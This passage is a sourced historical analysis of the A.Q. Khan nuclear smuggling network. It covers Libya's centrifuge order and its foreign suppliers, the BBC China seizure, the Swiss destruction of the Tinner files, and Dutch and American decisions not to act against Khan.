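State approval looks least likely for the sale to Libya. Khan says only that a friend of Bhutto's, who was also dead by 2004, told him the prime minister had cleared the sale. Pakistan had little to gain, and the business continued after Khan lost his laboratory. He also had the parts made abroad. Albright told Pollack that KRL could not have made enough machines and that trying to "would have been noticed". Khan would have had little reason to avoid notice if the army had approved the sale.

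North Korea is the strongest case for official involvement. Clary's argument that the benefits were small is weakest there, because Pakistan got missiles that could reach major Indian cities. The government invited the North Koreans to Kahuta and let them work beside the centrifuge shops for years. At least a few senior officers probably knew about the centrifuges or took care not to ask. The claim that an army chief approved the transfer still rests on Khan's word and a letter he supplied. Pakistani files might have settled the question, but Khan admits advising his colleagues not to keep papers that could link Pakistan to North Korea.

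## Libya's order for a complete enrichment plant

Libya ordered a whole enrichment plant from the network: 10,000 centrifuges, the pipework to join them, uranium gas to feed them and a workshop to make more. Iran and North Korea bought samples, parts and drawings and then built most of their centrifuges themselves, but Libya had too little industry to do that. Khan's partners hired engineering firms in several countries to make the parts for Libya's plant.

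### From the first offer to the first machines

Libya had been trying to develop a centrifuge since the early 1980s with the help of a foreign expert, who left in 1992 without getting one to work. Khan made his first offer in January 1984. According to the IAEA's final report on the programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), he told a senior Libyan official what enrichment would require and offered to sell the technology. Libya declined because it thought the work was beyond its scientists and industry. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, a scholarly chapter on Libya's nuclear decisions, Khan turns Libya down for much the same reason. The IAEA's version is probably more reliable, since the agency had questioned both Libyan officials and members of the network.

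Talks resumed in late 1989, and by January 1991 Libya had agreed to buy L-1 technology (L-1 and L-2 are the inspectors' names for Libya's P-1s and P-2s). Libya received some drawings and components but no complete machine, and thought it had paid too much. A UN embargo in 1992 stopped the rest of the deal. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and received some of it. This probably explains how parts ordered by Libya ended up in Iran.

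Libya told inspectors in December 2003 that its dealings with the network began in 1995. It disclosed earlier contacts in 2007 and 2008, after members of the network had told the IAEA about them. Crail notes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not indicate that Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability.

In 1995 Libya went back to the network, this time for L-2 centrifuges. It first received 20 assembled L-1s and components for 200 more, in 1997. The May edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) reports that the 200 sets lacked aluminium rotors and magnets. At least one of the casings had been in service in Pakistan, the supplier's country, until 1987.

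Libya says it completed its first successful test of a single L-1 by October 2000. In 2004 the IAEA reported two successful high-speed tests between May and December 2002, but these may have been later tests. In late 2000 Libyan engineers also began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was finished by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. The three cascades needed 92 machines, but the 1997 delivery had included rotors for only 20. More rotors may have come later, since the IAEA found in June 2004 that some other shipments had contained cylinders for L-1 rotors.

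### What 10,000 machines could have produced

Two sample L-2 centrifuges arrived in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. It also ordered feed and withdrawal stations, vacuum equipment, cascade piping and electrical drives.

The IAEA gives no rating for the L-2. At 5 SWU per centrifuge a year, the low end of the usual range for the P-2, the plant would have had a capacity of 50,000 SWU a year. At about 193 SWU per kilogram, it could have produced 259 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, enough for ten weapons at 25 kg each. A rating of 6 SWU would have raised this to about 311 kg, enough for twelve weapons. Breakdowns like those at Kahuta would have reduced output in either case.

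To produce 259 kg a year, the plant would also have needed about 57 tonnes of natural uranium. Libya had about 1,587 tonnes of uranium in ore concentrate from Niger, but no plant to turn the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. It discussed buying 20 tonnes of the gas from the network and received about 2 tonnes. About two-thirds of the gas's weight is uranium, so 2 tonnes would have yielded about 6 kg of weapons-grade material, a quarter of what one bomb needs.

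L-2 components began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but they included none of the rotating parts a centrifuge needs to enrich uranium. Libya had ordered 10,000 machines and had only the two samples in complete form. In January 2004 inspectors found the components still in unopened boxes. A consignment of gas-handling equipment never arrived, according to the August edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004).

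The network had tried to have the rotors made in South Africa. In late 2000 a company in Dubai sent a specialised lathe for making them to Tradefin, an engineering firm near Johannesburg. The plan failed because the special steel was not available in South Africa, and the lathe went back to Dubai in December 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. American officials later found it in Libya.

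Libya was meanwhile setting up its own workshop, Project Machine Shop 1001. It was originally meant to make replacements and additional centrifuges after the first 10,000 had arrived. But investigators had not identified any workshop making the steel rotors, and according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, a report on a 2004 study of the network, Libya's workshop might have had to make any parts the network could not supply. If those included the rotors, Libya would have had to make the most difficult component even though it had less industry than the network's other customers.

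### Tahir's office in Dubai

The man who coordinated the Libyan order was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. He took over his family's trading company in 1985 and met Khan through selling air-conditioning equipment to KRL. Most of what is public about his role comes from a statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), based largely on what Tahir told the police. He said that in 1994 or 1995 he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran, and that an Iranian had paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases. (The New World gives the same price for the 1987 sale, so somebody may have confused the two deals.)

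Tahir went with Khan to meet the Libyans in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai. He also found manufacturers, paid them and forwarded their goods. He told police that the network was loose and had no head or deputy head, though he had good reason to play down his rank.

The IAEA lists thirteen countries from which the network obtained components and equipment for Libya: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The table covers some of the better-documented contributions, mostly as Tahir and the South African investigators described them.

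| Country | Contribution | Stated use or customer | What a licensing office could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes | A Malaysian factory | A sale of metal |
| Malaysia | 14 types of centrifuge part | Oil and gas industry, Dubai | Nothing, because no law covered the parts |
| South Africa | Piping, feed and withdrawal systems | A refinery, later water purification | Nothing, because nobody applied for a permit |
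| Turkey | Electrical cabinets and voltage regulators | Not recorded | Electrical goods bound for Dubai |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools and a furnace | A workshop | General industrial equipment |

### The factory in Malaysia

Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, had about 30 permanent staff at a factory in Shah Alam, outside Kuala Lumpur. Tahir had first thought of making the parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he offered the work to SCOPE, presenting it as an order for the oil and gas industry. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time.

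Urs Tinner, a son of the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner, joined the factory as a consultant in April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation. He took back the drawings for each component as soon as the staff had finished it and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. By then SCOPE had sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai, the last in August.

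The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know they were making centrifuge parts, and some evidence supports this. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board looked at photographs of the parts and could not tell what they were for, because the same shapes could fit many industrial or household machines. SCOPE made none of the rotating parts, which would have been easier to recognise.

However, the police may not have been impartial. The prime minister's son was a major shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, and the police statement ends by putting most of the responsibility on Europeans. The police also said the aluminium was not a controlled item, but *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), notes that some of the goods were on international dual-use lists. ISIS later obtained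 hundreds of the metal supplier's papers, which also show the suppliers and buyers writing to one another fairly openly. Malaysian law did not control parts of this kind, so even a suspicious manager would have had no licence to apply for.

### The pipework in South Africa

The South African part of the order began at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer who ran a consulting firm near Johannesburg, whether he could supply "certain pipe work systems". Wisser's firm no longer made piping, so Tahir offered him $1 million to find a firm that did. Wisser was going through an expensive divorce. He told the police that Tahir had said the pipes were for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates, and that he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that".

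Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, the owner of Tradefin, who had worked on South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s. Meyer later admitted that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant. His lawyer said he did not know it was for Libya, which is believable because Tahir refused to meet Meyer and never told him where to send it. Wisser and his colleague Daniel Geiges at first said they had thought the system was for water purification. Wisser dropped this defence and pleaded guilty in 2007, but still claimed to have believed until mid-2003 that the customer was Pakistan. DW reported that both men had soon recognised the drawings as those of an enrichment plant.

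Over three years Tradefin built a two-storey assembly of steel pipes, pumps and valves in an open part of the factory, where visitors could see it. Workers then tested it, took it apart and packed it into 11 freight containers in the right order for reassembly. A South African official estimated that it weighed 200 tonnes and was worth about $33 million.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the system was for 1,000 centrifuges and could have supported several bombs a year. But at 5 SWU each, 1,000 L-2s could produce only about 26 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one bomb. Libya told the IAEA that its engineers had studied a complete set of supporting equipment for 10,000 L-2s in another African country. That was almost certainly the Tradefin system, so either the newspaper's figure of 1,000 was too low or the engineers had seen equipment that police did not find there.

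Unlike Malaysia, South Africa had a law against this. Minty, South Africa's chief non-proliferation official, told the IAEA's board that the feed, withdrawal and piping systems were all on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list (*A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network*, 2007). The lathe was on the dual-use list. *Conviction of Mr G Wisser for contraventions of nuclear control regulations* (2007), by the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction, reports that Wisser eventually admitted to importing and re-exporting the lathe in breach of the controls.

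A licensing office can usually judge only the applications it receives, and Meyer did not apply. A metal trader or a maker of electrical cabinets would have told it little, because their goods had obvious ordinary uses. Sending everything through Dubai also hid the destination. An official would have needed the customer's name or the full list of parts to connect a metal sale in Singapore with a set of pipes in South Africa, and few people outside Tahir's and Khan's circle had either.

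In December 2003 the Americans asked South Africa to look into Tradefin, but the police found only that a lathe had come in and gone out again. Wisser was frightened and urged Meyer to melt the system down and burn the drawings. Meyer did neither because, according to his lawyer, he thought of the system as a work of art. The police found all 11 containers when they raided the factory on 1 September 2004.

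### The seizure of the BBC China's cargo

In late September 2003 American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The German authorities contacted the owner, who ordered the ship into the Italian port of Taranto after it had passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya. On 3 or 4 October, depending on the account, officials in Taranto removed five containers of aluminium parts, still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo.

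The boxes held 2,208 centrifuge casings, enough for a little over a fifth of Libya's order. American officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). That valuation is hard to reconcile with SCOPE's price of about $3.4 million for all four of its shipments, unless the officials based it on what Libya had paid the network.

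The search missed another container of L-2 components, which reached Libya in March 2004, when Libya reported it to the IAEA. Tahir told the police that castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier had also been on the ship, and that nobody had stopped them. Two weeks after the seizure, he said, he sent on a consignment of electrical cabinets through Dubai, and it also arrived.

### Libya gives up its programme

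Libya had been talking to the British and Americans for more than six months by then. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, and Muammar Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the British intelligence service MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, reconstructs the talks from interviews with nine former officials. The two sides met in Europe in April, May and August but could not agree on verification. The Americans would offer nothing until they could check that Libya was disarming. In early September Qaddafi objected to inspections but said "visits" by experts might be acceptable, without setting a date.

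On 7 October a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the seizure and showed them evidence of their centrifuge programme. They agreed to a visit, and the first American and British experts arrived on 19 October.

The Libyans explained that the shipment had been arranged before the talks began, by people who knew nothing of them. The original order was older than the talks, but SCOPE was still sending parts to Dubai in August 2003. In May, two men who said they were Egyptian had spent a week testing the pipework at Tradefin. They were probably the Libyan engineers who later described such a visit to the IAEA. Soon afterwards Meyer received a payment that, according to Wisser, came from Libya. Somebody in Libya was therefore still paying for the plant during the talks, but may well not have known about them, because both sides kept them secret.

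The October visitors left convinced that Libya was holding back, particularly about its nuclear work. The British and Americans confronted the Libyans with more evidence in late November. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted having a nuclear weapons programme and disclosed weapon design papers they had received from the network. On 16 December the two sides spent six hours in London negotiating what Libya would say in public. Tony Blair telephoned Qaddafi two days later, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

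### Did the seizure change Qaddafi's mind?

John Bolton, then the US under-secretary of state for arms control, said in September 2004 that the seizure had played "a major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. The Arms Control Association's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, which quotes the remark, says officials were presenting the seizure as a success for the administration's new interdiction programme. Shortly after Libya's announcement, a senior intelligence official had told reporters that the seizure had not prompted the decision because talks were already under way, according to the Arms Control Association. Both men had a stake in the question, Bolton in the interdiction programme and the intelligence official in the talks, which the CIA had been running. Other officials took positions in between. One, quoted in Dawn's *Seizure of N-parts led to Libya's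 decision*, thought one could argue for a causal link but that it was hard to be definite.

The seizure probably explains why inspectors were in Libya by late October, since Libya had avoided setting a date for months and agreed to one within days of hearing about the ship. It cannot explain why Libya opened the talks in March, before the seizure. Losing the parts perhaps mattered less, because Libya had already received many others, and none of them could enrich uranium without rotors.

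Libya had learned how much the British and Americans knew. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that Libya repeatedly confessed only what the two governments already knew, and that the same pattern appears in its later dealings with the IAEA over the contacts of the 1980s. The chapter's main argument, though, is that threats and exposure were not enough, because Qaddafi also needed to believe that the United States would not attack or try to overthrow him after he had disarmed. Blair's promise of a positive response fits this argument, as does Libya's defiance of pressure in earlier years. But the seizure, the evidence and the assurances all came within about eleven weeks, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

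The seizure most likely hastened and broadened a deal that Libya already wanted. Libya was still concealing nuclear work in October, after a British officer had shown it the evidence. Without the seizure, it might have offered to give up its chemical weapons but kept the centrifuges secret.

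## The nuclear weapon designs and the files on the Tinner computers

Libya got the weapon design papers it disclosed in December 2003 from the network in late 2001 or early 2002, before most of the centrifuge parts. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, describes them as a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a missile warhead. China had tested the warhead in 1966, and Pakistan acquired the design in the early 1980s. Albright thinks Khan used the design as an incentive to buy the far more expensive centrifuges, and that it suited him because nothing in it obviously pointed to Pakistan.

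The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on the design, and judged that the country could not have made the components. The papers are now outside Libya under the agency's seal. Investigators also found weapon information in Iran and Switzerland, and press reports have sometimes confused the three sets.

| | Libya's papers | Iran's document | The Tinner files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An older warhead design | Casting uranium metal, one step in making a weapon | Newer and more compact designs, with much else |
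| Likely origin | China, through Pakistan | The network's 1987 sale | Pakistan, through Khan |
| Form when found | Documents | Document | Mostly encrypted computer files |

### The casting document and the newer files

The casting document, which Iran says came with the P-1 drawings in 1987, is evidence that the network offered help with weapons as well as enrichment from its first known sale. It is weaker evidence of what Iran wanted, because a seller can include material the buyer did not request.

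In its September 2008 report on Libya, the IAEA compared the Iranian document with papers that members of the network had kept for themselves. Those papers also covered casting, but they were more up to date and included machining and the testing of weapon components. Unless the sellers had held back a better version in 1987, someone had since been adding newer material to the collection.

The same report said that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. This applied to centrifuge technology and, "more disturbing", to weapon design. An IAEA official quoted in The Independent's *Blueprint for nuclear bomb on internet, warns UN* said that "the genie is out of the bottle", but that the design was not complete. The article also says that Libya had received an up-to-date blueprint electronically. The IAEA's report does not support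 that, because it describes the newer material as held by network members.

### The Tinners and the CIA

The files that caused the most trouble in the network belonged to Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss vacuum engineer who had dealt with Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco. Urs was a consultant at the factory in Malaysia, and Marco managed the family firm's accounts. Albright and Rietz's account of the 2012 trial, *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, reports that all three admitted knowingly helping Libya's weapons programme from the late 1990s until June 2003. The judges put the family's income from the network and the CIA at 25.6 million Swiss francs, of which 22.5 million came from Tahir, who coordinated the Libyan order.

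On 18 June 2003 the Tinners signed a million-dollar contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. Friedrich told the court that they also received a daily rate and payment for special jobs. These jobs included selling to the CIA goods that they had made for the network but could no longer deliver.

Accounts differ on when the cooperation began. Press reports said Urs had been helping the CIA since about 2000, and in a Swiss documentary he claimed to have sabotaged equipment bound for enrichment plants, according to Dawn. But Friedrich testified that he had made the first contact himself, and his answers suggested that this was in 2003. Urs did not contradict him. The Tinners admitted knowing by 1998 or 1999 that they were working for a Libyan bomb, so if Friedrich's account is right, they knowingly did this work for at least four years before changing sides. The judges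 concluded that they changed sides mainly out of fear and for money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay.

The Tinners apparently did not tell the CIA about the weapon designs. Albright therefore calls their help partial at best.

### From the seizure to the shredder

Swiss prosecutors opened a case against the brothers in October 2004, the month Urs was arrested in Germany. Germany extradited him in May 2005, and the Swiss arrested Friedrich and Marco that September, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011).

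The seized files were hard to read because the Tinners had encrypted them. In 2008 Albright put their total size at over 1,000 megabytes. In 2012 he and Rietz put it at 500 gigabytes, about 500 times larger, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. The 2008 figure may cover only some of the files.

IAEA experts called in by the prosecutors identified plans for nuclear weapons among the files. Albright writes that Pakistani officials were shocked when the agency told them, because they realised the designs had to be their own. Pakistan publicly denied this, saying that no foreigner had access to its designs. The evidence that the designs were Pakistani is therefore largely Albright's account of what officials said in private, although Khan could obviously have supplied them.

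The Swiss justice minister, Christoph Blocher, learned that his own prosecutors had bomb plans from the American attorney general, on 12 July 2006. This comes from GPK and GPDel's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the annual report of the Swiss parliament's control committees and of their delegation for intelligence matters. (The Christian Science Monitor's *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?* has American intelligence cracking the codes only in 2007, which must be too late.)

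The United States proposed that Switzerland hand the plans to a state entitled to have nuclear weapons, and offered Swiss prosecutors continued access to them there. The Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, never considered this offer. Blocher later said that on a visit to Washington in 2007 he refused an American request for the files. That August, the cabinet declined to let prosecutors charge the Tinners, or American agents, with illegal intelligence work.

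On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet used emergency powers in the constitution to order the destruction of everything seized from the Tinners, including all copies, by the end of the year. According to *Fall Tinner* (2009), GPDel's report on the affair, the order included the harmless files because nobody had separated them from the weapon plans in time, and the cabinet expected the destruction to make the criminal case collapse. Officials spent until late December gathering the files and destroyed them in February 2008, with the IAEA watching.

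The public heard about it on 23 May 2008, after a week of press reports. Expatica (2008) reported that President Pascal Couchepin read a prepared statement and took no questions.

### Was it right to destroy the files?

According to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*, Couchepin gave two reasons for destroying the plans: the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Switzerland, as a state without nuclear weapons, from keeping them, and they might fall into the hands of terrorists or an unauthorised state. Critics suspected a third reason, that the United States wanted the evidence gone.

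The treaty gave the cabinet a reason to destroy the weapon plans after a trial, but not before one, and no reason to destroy the rest of the files. The IAEA set out its legal view in June 2009, when the Swiss asked about copies that had since turned up. It said that a state without nuclear weapons may not, in principle, possess weapon plans, but that the state's reason for having them matters and prosecuting a suspect is a relevant purpose. Until the prosecution is over, access should be limited to those who absolutely need it, and afterwards destruction is the safest course. The IAEA also said that international law did not forbid Switzerland to hold the papers on uranium enrichment.

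Theft was a real risk, and a stolen copy could have done harm far beyond Switzerland. But the delegation pointed out in January 2009 that the cabinet had not taken up the danger until 16 months after the justice ministry learned of the plans. At that point there was no specific threat, and the security of the files could still have been improved. A diplomat quoted in Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* thought that a country able to protect billions in numbered bank accounts could guard "a few CDs".

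American pressure probably explains more. Former Bush administration officials told the New York Times that the United States had urged destruction less to thwart terrorists than to hide the Tinners' work for the CIA, according to Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008). The American offer to let prosecutors consult the weapon plans abroad suggests that Washington was also worried about the plans themselves. The delegation concluded that the cabinet had met American demands by destroying everything. Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case* reports that the delegation's chairman, Claude Janiak, said the government had been wrong but had acted under pressure, without saying whose.

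If Switzerland had handed the plans to another government, its courts would have depended on a foreign power, perhaps one with agents implicated in the case, for access to their evidence. The cabinet cited sovereignty when it rejected this option in 2009. But it could have kept the plans under guard in Switzerland until the trial was over, roughly as it later did with the copies.

The delegation objected mainly on constitutional grounds. The cabinet had taken evidence away from an independent investigation without naming any specific foreign-policy harm that only this step could prevent, and the delegation judged the decision disproportionate. The police chief had then forbidden his officers to help the examining magistrate, the independent official leading the preliminary investigation, replace the lost files with copies from elsewhere. The cabinet backed him and still maintained that it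 had acted lawfully.

Destroying the files also made it harder to establish what the network had done. Within days Khan told journalists that the papers would have done much to prove his innocence. The other evidence against him makes that very hard to believe, but nobody can now use the originals to refute it.

### Thirty-nine forgotten binders

On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case came across a copy of the police's final report on the Tinners, with 39 binders of annexes, in his office's archive. Some of the annexes were weapon plans.

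In spring 2006 the federal police made a copy of the report for their own use and asked the prosecutors if they wanted one too. Somebody on the administrative side accepted, to save photocopying later, but did not tell the prosecutor. The binders went into the archive for lack of space elsewhere and were forgotten rather than hidden. The destruction order also missed copies of case papers that had reached two federal courts through the Tinners' appeals. One of the courts wrote to the justice ministry in April 2009 to ask what precautions it should take, but the ministry says the letter never arrived.

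The cabinet did not repeat its order to destroy everything. An IAEA expert sorted the binders in March 2009, and on 7 May the magistrate received 24 of the 39. In June the cabinet decided to destroy 103 pages of weapon plans and replace them with descriptions. Lawyers and judges could read the enrichment papers and take notes by hand, but not copy them. The delegation found this absurd, because Swiss law allowed any private person or firm to own the same enrichment papers.

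The Federal Criminal Court wanted the weapon plans kept until the case was over. Kley, a legal scholar interviewed by Basler Zeitung (2009), also thought the government should wait, and saw no reason for its hurry over papers that were several years old. On 9 July the magistrate searched the federal police's premises with the help of the Bern cantonal police. He failed to get the files, but took a safe that he believed contained the keys to them.

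That month, the IAEA's expert told Janiak that the plans did not contain everything needed to build a weapon and that using them in a prosecution would be legal. After officials removed the duplicates, 58 of the 103 pages remained, and the cabinet put off destroying them.

The government's handling of one binder suggests that it still cared about the CIA connection. Binder 10 contained information on the Tinners' cooperation with American intelligence. In early July a correction to the June decision added it to the material for destruction, but according to a second correction, the cabinet had only meant to withhold it from the prosecution. When the delegation's vice-chairman went to read it, an official at first refused to let him, although the law gives the delegation access to any document it asks for. The danger of bomb plans alone does not easily explain this secrecy, though the episode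 could have been an administrative muddle.

### The plea agreement

The magistrate recommended charges in December 2010. The Tinners then sought a plea agreement, and in December 2011 the prosecutors charged them under the War Material Act with aiding an illegal nuclear weapons programme. On 25 September 2012 the Federal Criminal Court in Bellinzona accepted the deal. Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* gives the sentences as 50 months for Urs, 41 months for Marco and a suspended two years for Friedrich. (Albright and Rietz report 2.4 years for Marco, probably a slip for 3.4.) The sons had spent about as long in custody as their sentences required before their release in December 2008 and January 2009, so neither went back to prison.

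The judges thought the sentences too light, especially for Friedrich, whom they saw as the ringleader. They did not accept the work for the CIA as an important mitigating circumstance, because the Tinners would not explain what it had contributed. They still approved the agreement, because rejecting it would have led to an ordinary trial. According to Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, that trial would very probably have ended in acquittals or dropped charges because so much evidence was gone.

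Albright and Rietz, who think the case ended acceptably, argue that enough evidence had resurfaced for the prosecutors to rebuild a compelling case. The judges were evidently less confident. The copies may have been enough to make the Tinners bargain but not enough to make a conviction safe. Some files were permanently lost, and by 2011 the seized drives and the forensic images of other drives no longer existed. Most of the accounting records were also gone, so the court could not work out how much the family had earned or whether they had hidden any of it.

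The convictions were for helping Libya and, in Marco's case, also for forgery. They did not establish whether anyone had passed on the newer weapon designs. In 2008 the Tinners had refused to tell the Swiss authorities where the designs were, and the short proceedings gave them little reason to reveal the location.

### How many copies existed?

TagesWoche's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that when the judgments became final in early 2013, the justice ministry destroyed the binders' weapon plans and enrichment papers under IAEA supervision, except for a few enrichment papers that the agency requested. These were the last copies the Swiss government had publicly said it was keeping, but others had existed outside its control for years.

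| Copies | What is known |
|---|---|
| Seized drives, papers and forensic images | The government destroyed them in February 2008 |
| The prosecutors' 39 binders | Overlooked until December 2008; sensitive papers destroyed in 2013 |
| Case papers at two federal courts | The 2007 order missed them |
| Evidence shared with other governments, advisers and the IAEA | The Swiss order did not apply to it |
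| Computers in Bangkok and other cities | Reportedly held the same weapon design; no full count is public |
| Files the Tinners may have kept elsewhere | Suspected, but not found |

It is also unclear whether the United States obtained the designs from the Swiss. Albright expected in 2008 that it had received at least some of the files before the shredding. Blocher said he refused the American request, which suggests that it did not, though a later or partial transfer is still possible.

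The Swiss search failed under fairly easy conditions. The copies were on paper, in government buildings, and officials had made them in the course of their work. The delegation thought that systematically checking who had made, passed on and stored the files would have found the archive set. But the order was so secret that few people could be asked, a problem Albright and Rietz also identify. Members of a smuggling ring would have left no such trail, and had strong reasons not to help.

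Centrifuge parts are easier to account for than computer files. Officials at Taranto could count the casings they seized and compare them with Libya's order. Copying a file leaves the original intact, and there is no known total to check the copies against. To show that no copies of the Tinner files were left, investigators would have needed a complete record of every copy ever made, or truthful testimony from everyone who had the chance to make one, and they had neither.

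The designs had reached the Tinners through the network, and the reported finds in Bangkok and elsewhere suggest that others had them too. A senior IAEA official told Albright that other people were bound to have received the digital designs, but he could not say who. Crail wrote that it was uncertain whether Iran or North Korea had received them. Both wanted a warhead small enough for a missile, which made them plausible buyers but does not show that either bought the designs.

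The plans were incomplete, and anyone who bought an undiscovered copy would still need highly enriched uranium and the industrial capacity of a state to build a bomb. For a country that already had both, the designs could shorten the work considerably. Albright and Rietz suspected that the Tinners still had some of the designs, so they wanted the American and Swiss governments to keep watching the family after the trial.

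## What Western intelligence knew and why governments waited

The Dutch security service, the BVD, first looked into Khan's behaviour in 1975, and Pakistan arrested him in 2004. Between those dates, officials in The Hague, Washington and London mostly waited, although they had several chances to stop him or his suppliers.

### The Netherlands in 1975 and 1986

Most of what is public about the BVD's knowledge in 1975 comes from the interior minister's answers to parliament's intelligence committee in October 1979. The economics ministry had given Khan's job at FDO a low security grading, so the BVD checked only his records in 1972, and it found nothing against him. In 1975 officials learned that he had taken a special interest in parts of the centrifuge project. A second BVD inquiry did not establish that he had obtained vital data, and he left for Pakistan soon afterwards. The committee's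 report, *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (Tweede Kamer, 1979), adds that his two weeks of translation work inside the Almelo plant came to light only after that inquiry. The second inquiry therefore seems to have missed the best reason to worry about him.

Another warning came in August 1975, when S. A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, asked a Dutch company for centrifuge inverters, according to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In October, Khan's employers moved him away from enrichment work. The authorities could have searched his house or arrested him, but they left him free to travel.

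In August 2005, Ruud Lubbers said on Dutch radio that the Netherlands had held off acting against Khan in 1975 and 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about his activities, as Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports. Lubbers was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister in 1986. For thirty years, the official explanation had been, in effect, that nobody had enough evidence.

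Lubbers was well placed to know, but he was guarded. His interview remarks quoted in Rediff (2005) begin with "I think" and describe what American agencies commonly do, not a conversation he remembered. In a January 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a Labour MP cited press reports of a different account, in which Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and had assumed he therefore did not need to have Khan prosecuted. Lubbers also had a motive for blaming the Americans, because his ministry was responsible for the security of the centrifuge project.

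Lubbers had also had an earlier chance to raise the matter. He and Joop den Uyl, who had been prime minister in 1975, were two of the four members of the committee that questioned the interior minister in 1979. The committee did not mention the CIA in its report, possibly out of discretion. But it also complained that the government had assigned civil servants to look for civil servants' mistakes, which is odd if Lubbers and den Uyl knew that the "mistake" had been a favour to an ally.

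What the Americans did next does not look much like surveillance either. As late as March 1978 the State Department told the British that it knew of no Pakistani work on centrifuges. If the CIA had let Khan go in order to follow him, it had either learned almost nothing by then or not told the officials who needed to know. (The department may, of course, have been keeping something from the British.)

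Little other evidence supports Lubbers's claim. According to the Carnegie chronology, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, but it places both occasions in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and it appeared a month after Lubbers's interview. The State Department would not comment on events so long past, according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*. The Dutch justice minister said that he knew of no source for the claim, but this settles little because the criminal file on Khan had disappeared. In SP's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the ‘Islamic’ nuclear bomb* (2016), the Socialist MP Ronald van Raak proposed an inquiry by the intelligence watchdog, which can read all of the security service's files.

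A CIA request in 1986 is easier to believe, because by then Washington was shielding Pakistan from America's own sanctions laws. A Dutch court had convicted Khan in absentia in 1983, and an appeal court had overturned the verdict on a technicality in 1985. Prosecutors could have started again, but the cabinet said a new trial would probably achieve little beyond another conviction in absentia. That reason is enough to explain the decision without CIA pressure.

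### What an arrest in 1975 would have changed

An arrest in the autumn of 1975 would probably have come too late to keep all the designs in the Netherlands. Pakistan was already approaching URENCO's suppliers in August, which suggests that Khan had begun to pass information on. A search of his house might have recovered papers, but his lawyer could have pointed out that FDO had let him take classified reports home for translation. Khan had also not yet written the letters asking Veerman for secrets. Even in 2006, the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told parliament that Khan had probably not taken any blueprints. Even after an arrest, Khan might well have been back in Pakistan within a year or two.

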